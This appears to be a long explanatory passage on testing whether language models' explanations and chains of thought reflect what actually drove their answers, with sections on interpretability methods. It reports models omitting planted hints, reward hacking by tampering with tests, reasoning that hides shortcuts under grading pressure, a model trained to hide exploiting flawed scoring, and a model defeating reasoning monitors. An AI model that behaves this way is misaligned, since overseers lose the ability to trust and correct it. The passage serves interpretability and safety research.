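A researcher who wants to know why a simulated participant chose "join" can ask it. Hullman and colleagues describe behavioural scientists who do this and treat the reply as evidence. Xie and colleagues (2024) had GPT models play trust games, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who can return some of it. They also collected the models' reasons and judged whether these expressed beliefs, desires and intentions consistent with the decisions. Tranchero and colleagues (2024) recommend simulated participants for exploring the mechanisms behind an effect, partly because researchers can prompt them "to justify strategic choices".

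A reason that fits the choice is weak evidence of where the choice came from, because a language model can write a fitting reason for almost any choice. One check Wang suggests is to swap the outcome. In the pension experiment, a researcher could tell the model that it had answered "don't join" when it had answered "join", and ask why. If its reasons for the false answer were as convincing as those for the real one, then convincing reasons would be no evidence of where the real answer came from.

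Binz and colleagues used a harder test. They took a strategy that a language model had described, built a new cognitive model that followed it, and measured how well this model predicted choices. A vague description would fail this test because nobody could build a working model from it. But passing does not rule out a different strategy that predicts the same choices.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test stated reasons more directly if they control one of the causes of an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a feature to their prompts that biased models toward particular answers, then checked whether the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, mentioned it. According to Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, they found that the chain of thought could systematically omit a feature that had demonstrably driven the answer. Yanda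 Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length, and found that these models mentioned using a hint in only a minority of cases.

Eftekharizadeh ran a version of the test on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each began with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was some option $X$, which was always wrong. The models also answered every question without this sentence, because they sometimes choose $X$ anyway. The effect of the hint is the difference:

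$$P(\text{answer}=X \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{answer}=X \mid \text{no hint})$$

Three small open models chose $X$ about 22% of the time without the hint and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers. Llama-3.2-3B attributed its answer to the expert in 0.4% of its explanations, Qwen3-1.7B in 1.8% and Qwen3-8B in 6.4%. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.1% of cases where it had followed the hint and 16.7% of cases where it had not.

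These percentages may not apply to larger models, or to explanations longer than the 48 tokens that Eftekharizadeh allowed. The models also wrote these explanations after answering, with the Qwen models' reasoning mode switched off. Training can change such rates greatly. In 2025, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge when a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" had influenced it, which raised the share of responses that did so from 8% to 42%. They then trained the model on tasks that rewarded it for following other hints, and the share rose to 94%. After this second stage, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage.

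Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation could omit the hint for two reasons. The computation that writes the explanation may produce a plausible story from the answer alone, or it may use the hint without mentioning it. The text would look the same either way. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, since a model could repeat it from the prompt without having relied on it. Researchers therefore need to include hints that made no difference, to see whether the model's explanations describe those as influences too.

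### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered models' chains of thought to see whether their answers changed. Suppose a model has to work out how much someone saves in a year if they earn £2,000 a month and save 5% of it. The model writes that 5% of £2,000 is £100, and that this comes to £1,200 over twelve months. A researcher can change £100 to £150 and let the model continue from there. If it now answers £1,800, it was calculating from the written steps. The researcher can also cut the reasoning off after a few words and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same, the missing steps were not needed.

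An unchanged answer doesn't mean that the written steps were false. The model may have detected the error, or it may have done the same calculation internally as well as in writing. It may even have reached its answer before writing most of the steps, as Wang notes researchers have observed in some reasoning models.

A changed answer shows that the written steps mattered, but not that they were the only influence. A model might follow the professor's hint by writing a bad argument for option A and then base its answer on that argument. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass this test, but it would fail the hint test because it never mentioned the professor. The test does not apply when a simulated participant gives its reason only after answering, because corrupting the reason then cannot change the answer.

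### When the grader reads the reasoning

The reliability of a chain of thought also depends on how the developer trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models often find shortcuts, such as tampering with the tests that check their code. Developers can penalise shortcuts, but if the grader reads the reasoning as well as the solution, a model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

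Google estimated the effect of training on the reasoning itself by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

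If the 26% fairly measures how many more shortcuts the model took, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, there were 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that penalising models for "bad thoughts" leads them to hide their intent. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally let graders see some models' reasoning during training. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading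 CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake with its own models. OpenAI still expects that enough grading pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative.

Users of a commercial model cannot tell from its chain of thought whether training put such pressure on it, so they depend on the company to find out and disclose it.

### What written reasoning is still good for

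Chains of thought can still be useful. OpenAI's 2025 study found that reasoning models often write out their plans, even including the phrase "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag misbehaviour by reading this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

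The text should also be informative on hard problems. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation a model can do before producing the next one. Writing down an intermediate result lets later tokens use it through attention. Earlier models wrote such text only when prompted to think step by step, whereas developers explicitly train reasoning models to produce it, as OpenAI explains in a separate article on monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises Google's report as showing that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but then does worse on hard tasks. This would be expected if the model needs the text for hard tasks.

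This defence is weakest for simulated participants. A model can answer a question about whether it would join a pension scheme without intermediate results, so it has little need to write down what determines its answer. Researchers may also not see the original reasoning. OpenAI suggested that a company could leave the chain of thought unrestricted and have a separate model summarise it for users.

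### Asking a model about its own states

Some researchers test whether models can report on themselves, an ability they call introspection. Eftekharizadeh summarises several of their results. Kadavath and colleagues found that models are reasonably good at judging whether they know an answer. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than an equally capable second model does, which suggests it has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. Lindsey added the internal representation of a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

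A model might describe itself accurately without introspection, by inferring the right report from the prompt or from general knowledge about language models. Singh and colleagues found that earlier positive results for introspection failed when compared with baselines that used only the input text. Even a model that can recognise a concept added to its activations may be unable to report accurately how it reached a decision. Claude, for instance, described adding two numbers by the method taught in school, although researchers had traced a different pathway. People also often misreport the causes of their behaviour.

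### Turning activations into text and back

Another approach is to translate the activations into words without asking the model to explain itself. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs (diagrams of which features influenced which others) already help researchers interpret activations, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that their outputs are themselves complex. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built an autoencoder whose intermediate form is English. It works as follows:

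1. The target model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, processes a text, and the researchers record its activation vector $h$ at one token and one layer.
2. A second network, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third network, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one where the researchers recorded $h$. It reads only $z$ and produces a vector $R(z)$.
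4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$.

The quantity they minimise, and the score they report, are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

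This formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries of texts. They had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write these summaries with a focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the rebuilding error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

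However, training on these summaries means the verbalizer learns from another language model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

One of their experiments resembles the hint test. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the translations of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to Opus's activation at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

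This is better evidence than a plausible translation alone, because changing what the translation described changed the answer in the expected direction. A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation of a half-written rhyme, worked about half the time. But the result with odd and even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not replicate it through Anthropic's public interface.

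The translations also suggested that Opus often recognised that it was being tested without writing so. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the transcripts had at least one translation that mentioned a test, and on 7 of these 10 Opus never mentioned one in its own text. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing tests. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. These rates are useful for comparing sets of tests, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigned a 20% probability to being tested. The same method might help psychologists detect when a simulated participant has recognised a published experiment.

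### False statements and missing ones

The translations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one translation falsely included a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from translations and compare them with the original texts. Claims were true more often when they concerned general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the rebuilding of activations from the translations improved. The researchers recommend reading the translations for themes and confirming any conclusion by another method.

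Researchers can check these claims only because they have the text that the model was reading. They have nothing comparable for checking claims about what the model was thinking, which usually interest them more. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain and report them as if they were there. It is also a black box, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement.

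Translations may omit information because of the layer at which researchers read the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the scoring program used in its training and to hide this. They trained one autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, and its translations mentioned the flawed scoring. The translations from another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual habits that came from the flaws but not the scoring itself. An investigator with only the later layer could have concluded that the model had no concept of the flawed scoring.

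Despite these faults, the method can give useful leads. AI agents investigating the same model used the earlier-layer autoencoder to identify the cause of its misbehaviour, without seeing the data used to train the model to misbehave. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did not do so reliably. But the method needs a lot of computing power. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took 16 high-end processors a day and a half, and translating every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The team has released its code and some trained autoencoders for open models, so outside researchers can at least use the method on those models.

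### Which words an activation makes more likely

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, look more narrowly for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no second language model to write descriptions. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in a result changes relative to a small change in each number in the input. For example, if raising one number in an activation by 0.01 raised one number in the final layer by 0.03, the entry for that pair would be 3.

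These effects vary from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right), \qquad s \ge t$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $y_s$ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position $s$. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual step after the last layer, which scores every entry in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to use. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than the effect an activation happens to have in one context.

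The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on working out 3² − 2. At one token of the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine" and later "seven", although none of these words appeared in the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" in the activations, the model answered "Rugby".

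The directions that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's full representations of various concepts into a part that the lens could read and a part that it could not. The readable part held only 6–7% of the variance. When they used this part to swap one item for another, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the unreadable part, scaled to the same size.

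The researchers also tested introspection. They told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations and asked what it detected, while adding the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations in the user's part of the prompt. In most trials, the model output the added word. The prompt text was the same for every word, so a baseline that used only the text could not have identified the right one. However, the researchers chose these directions because they make the model likely to output particular words, which makes this result less surprising. Still, the model output "lightning" only where it had to name the thought, not throughout its reply.

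A further experiment suggests why stated reasons leave things out. The model read a passage set in the past and either predicted the next word or answered a question about when the events took place. It predicted a suitable word, but "past" appeared in the lens only when it answered the question. So the tense affected what the model wrote without being in a form it was ready to report. A planted hint might affect an answer in the same way, which would explain why the model's explanation does not mention it, but the experiment did not test this.

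The lens gives noisy results in roughly the first third of the layers. In its basic form it covers only words that are single tokens, so a concept such as loss aversion, which takes several, would have no entry. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that when researchers stopped Claude from using these directions, it still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. The lens might therefore miss much of what a simulated participant does when answering a survey.

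### What would falsify a claim about self-explanation

These methods can show that an activation contains a piece of information, and sometimes that changing it changes the output. Eftekharizadeh asks what further evidence would show that a model's explanation depends on the cause of its answer. In the experiment with the expert's opinion, the evidence would have to show that the model run that writes the explanation is sensitive to which option the expert named.

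Eftekharizadeh argues that every favourable result needs a control that resembles the real test as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause. Only the amount by which the real effect exceeds the control effect counts as evidence. Eftekharizadeh applied this rule to three common kinds of evidence, holding the model's answer fixed at $X$ and changing only which wrong option the expert had named.

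| Kind of evidence | Favourable result | Control | What the control showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the hint's effect | They had 1.85 times the effect of random components | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The ratio fell short of the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance |
| Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run | The explanation's next-word probabilities shifted by 0.194 | Activations from a run in which the expert named a different option | They shifted by 0.189, almost the same |
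| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named | It predicted the activations' differences almost perfectly, with 94–97% of the variance explained | A direction from the same procedure with the option labels scrambled | In the strongest case, it reproduced 61–76% of the effect of erasing the real direction |

In the strongest case in the last row, Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction shifted the explanation only 0.28% as far as changing the expert's opinion did. That effect was still clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar geometry, so researchers using only this common control would have counted it as a success.

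A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value with the one it would have had if the expert had named another option. But these edits were about three times as large as those with scrambled labels and about twelve times as large as those with random directions, so their size could explain the result. The design also cannot separate which option the expert named from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, since both change together. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the evidence did not establish a link between the hint and the explanation in these models. He adds that failing the tests does not prove there is no link, since the hint could act through untested parts of the model.

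Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random vector as the control for their "reward" edit, which is a weaker test than changing an unrelated word in the same translations, running both versions through the reconstructor and adding the difference between the results, scaled to match the "reward" edit. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments come closer to this standard. They scaled the two parts of each concept to the same size and counted a swap as successful only when the specific item they had swapped in became likely, which a general disturbance would rarely cause. But they tested whether a model can name a concept, not whether it can explain a choice.

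To apply the standard to the pension experiment, suppose a model says it joined because the ticked box looked like advice from the employer. The researcher would first confirm that the tick changes the model's answers. Next, they would write two versions of the form that differ only in whether the tick came from the employer or from a printing fault, and find a direction in the activations that distinguishes them. They would then hold the answer at "join", edit that direction while the model explains itself, and compare the effect with that of an equal-sized edit to a direction fitted to scrambled labels. If the real direction changed the stated reason much more, the explanation would depend on how the model represented the source of the tick. To find out whether that representation also affected the choice, the researcher would have to edit the same direction while the model was choosing.

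## Tracing a pathway inside the model and testing it by intervention

The test for the pension form began with a guess that a direction in the activations separates an employer's tick from a printing fault. Often researchers have no good guess and have to search the activations for the steps that lead to an answer before they can test any of them. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour.

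### Probes need a guess

The probes that researchers have used to look for truth in a model's activations are among the simplest tools for searching them. A basic probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at one token and layer, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the text has some property, such as being in the past tense. Researchers collect examples with and without the property, then choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make $p$ as accurate as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. Researchers looked for properties such as grammatical category and sentence length.

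A probe can only look for a property that someone has thought of and has labelled examples for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, aiming to find its internal steps with as few prior assumptions as possible.

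### Why single neurons are hard to read

The entries of the expanded vector inside a feed-forward unit are called neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. This makes it hard to tell what the model has represented by listing its active neurons, as researchers could if one neuron responded only to pensions and another only to football.

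A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading concepts across several of them. For example, a network with two neurons, whose values can be negative, could represent three concepts as (1, 0) for "pension", (−0.5, 0.87) for "football" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "rain". The first neuron is nonzero for all three, so it can't be labelled with a single concept.

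Each concept can still be read from the neurons by multiplying its pair by the neurons' values entry by entry and adding up the products. For a text about pensions, "pension" scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. If the text is about pensions and football, the neurons hold the sum of the two pairs, (0.5, 0.87). "Pension" and "football" then score about 0.5 each, and "rain" scores −1. If all three concepts are present, the pairs cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement works only when few concepts are present at once, which is probably the case in most texts.

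### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Its intermediate form has many more entries than the activation vector has numbers. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) sets out a standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

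$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a long list $z$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h}$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every nonzero entry. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a description with 40 active features and a squared error of 30 has a loss of 50, while one with 100 active features and a squared error of 10 has a loss of 60. Training would favour the less accurate description because it uses fewer features.

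Training works by small adjustments, but a count of active features does not change smoothly, so researchers often replace it with a smooth function. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that explains Anthropic's method, uses a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as a feature becomes more active.

The features are learned without labels, so a researcher labels each one by reading the texts in which it is most active and checking which next words it makes more or less likely. Some are easy to label, such as one that is active on the word "digital" or one that makes the model likely to output "Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label. Language models can draft the labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

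People also misinterpret features. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was active when a number ending in 6 was being added to a number ending in 9. They first thought, from the example texts, that it represented a sum ending in 5, because that is what came next.

The features may also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A general feature can also be inactive on examples that more specific features cover. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate for New York or Los Angeles.

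A well-labelled feature that predicts an answer may do little to produce it. *The Culture Within* (2026) studied when language models depart from a stated cultural norm. One feature in the model Qwen predicted these departures with a score of 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen answer that departed from the norm had an 83% chance of ranking higher on the feature than one that followed it. Altering the feature while Qwen generated its answers changed only about 3% of them. The researchers concluded that many directions already carried the response by the layers where they intervened, and that the feature only reflected it.

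### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that autoencoder features are hard to trace through a feed-forward unit because each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinear function. They instead used a transcoder, which receives the same input as the feed-forward unit and learns to produce the same output, but through a wide layer in which only a few features are active.

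Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea so that each feature reads from one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They trained 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Substituting these features for all the feed-forward units gives a replacement model whose parts people can sometimes name.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a version built for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts where that model predicted the right next token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement and the 18-layer model ranked the same token highest on half of these prompts.

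To close this gap for a single prompt, the researchers add back the difference between what each feed-forward unit produced and what the features produced, and they fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. This reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, but the match is not evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would make any set of features match.

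They can then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (which they call error nodes) and the possible outputs. With the attention weights fixed, each node's direct effect on a later one is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. A source with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 adds 2 to the target. A feature's activation is the sum of the effects arriving at it, if that sum is above the feature's threshold.

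Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the connections and rescale them so that those arriving at each node sum to one. If $M$ is the table of rescaled connections, the total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $M$ covers direct connections, $M^2$ covers paths with two steps, and so on. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Suppose that "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to a "Texas" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output "Austin", and that "Dallas" also supplies 10% of that input directly. Its total influence on the answer is then 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40.

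Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. A completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, the default setting left 55 nodes and 0.70, and a harsher setting left 27 nodes and 0.58. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts become one supernode if all that matters for the prompt is that the word starts with a D.

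### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test for this method because researchers can examine a feature on every problem of a given kind. They plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to totals near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to final digits appears as a regular grid.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 57 feed into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. Another path determines the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeding into one for a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. Together, the estimate and the last digit favour 95, the number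 nearest 92 that ends in 5.

The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such intermediate entries because a feature only adds one number that depends on the first operand, another that depends on the second, and a constant, and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. The feature's totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four operands. At least one of the wrong sums would therefore also activate the feature. A feature that represents "the sum is 5" has to draw on earlier features that have already combined the operands.

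Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude for the sum and, when it answered 95, asked how it had reached that answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

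The features are also active outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active at the end of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

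### Scoring an intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers intervene on the original model. They often report the result of activation patching as a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

"Clean", "corrupted" and "patched" are values of the same measure, such as the probability of a particular answer. The clean value comes from the original prompt, and the corrupted value comes from a prompt altered to give a different answer. The patched value comes from the altered prompt after researchers insert some activations from the clean run. A score of 0 means the insertion did not change the measure, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

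Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "95" a probability of 0.90 on "36+59=" and 0.02 on "32+59=", where the right answer is 91. A researcher runs the second prompt but replaces the activations that carry the last digit with those from the first prompt. The probability of "95" rises to 0.68, giving a score of (0.68 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75. The last-digit path appears to account for most of the difference between the two runs.

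The score depends on which altered prompt the researcher chose. With "21+32=", the model would have estimated a sum near 53. Inserting a final 5 would then produce "55", and the probability of "95" might rise only from 0 to 0.018, for a score of 0.02. The path is the same, but the score is lower because the rest of the network no longer estimates a sum close to 95.

Inserting clean activations into an altered run tests whether a step is sufficient to restore the answer, given what the rest of the network is doing. The reverse procedure, inserting altered activations into a clean run, tests whether the step is necessary. For example, a researcher runs "36+59=" and inserts last-digit activations from "21+32=". The model would then tend to answer "93", and the probability of "95" might fall from 0.90 to 0.045. The formula gives 0.05, and a low score here means the step was necessary.

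The two tests can also conflict in the other direction. If the model had memorised the sum 36 + 59, for example, it could reach 95 by either recall or calculation.

| Arrangement inside the model | Score after restoring one path in the altered run | Score after disrupting one path in the clean run | Conclusion about that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both size and last digit | 0.02 | 0.05 | Necessary but not sufficient |
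| Either recall or calculation is enough | 0.95 | 0.97 | Sufficient but not necessary |

In the second case, a researcher who disrupted only one path at a time would conclude that neither recall nor calculation mattered. This is a practical problem because Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they investigated. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider necessity too strict a standard, since a mechanism can contribute to an answer the model would have given without it.

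In a more demanding test of sufficiency, researchers keep only the proposed circuit and replace everything else. Running the replacement model without corrections tests the whole set of features this way, and half of the predictions matched in that test. Ameisen and colleagues did not run such a test on their simplified diagrams, because these deliberately omit dull but essential parts. For example, a model cannot add without the features that mark a prompt as arithmetic, but those features do not explain why it answers 95 rather than 94.

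### What happened when researchers changed the features

In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features by flipping their sign. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted that estimate and left the last digit mostly intact. However, suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. So the experiments support the separation of the two paths better than they support any exact account of how the last-digit path works.

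In a test on a citation to *Polymer*, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the new feature because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

They ran a similar test on the prompt about Dallas to see whether Claude first works out the state or has memorised the sentence. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The state is therefore an intermediate step that affects the answer. The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut.

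Researchers can also use a graph to form a hypothesis about where in the text a computation happens. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They found planning features of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

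Both papers acknowledge weaknesses in these experiments. The researchers hold the model's activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph and don't test it. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely mostly on changes in the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their usual activation.

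Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic check, which is less open to the objection that they picked good examples. For pairs of features, they compared the influence calculated from the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is respectable but leaves many individual connections wrong or misjudged. They also made identical changes in the local copy and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

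### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. An attempt to explain a particular answer chosen in advance will therefore probably fail.

Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes, which influence the output but have no inputs or labels. Ameisen and colleagues call it "dark matter". In one example, Claude refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual prompts are probably the worst affected, because the features were trained to imitate the model on ordinary text.

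The method also holds the attention weights fixed and doesn't explain them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that Claude predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why attention picked out that word, presumably because it follows "Aunt".

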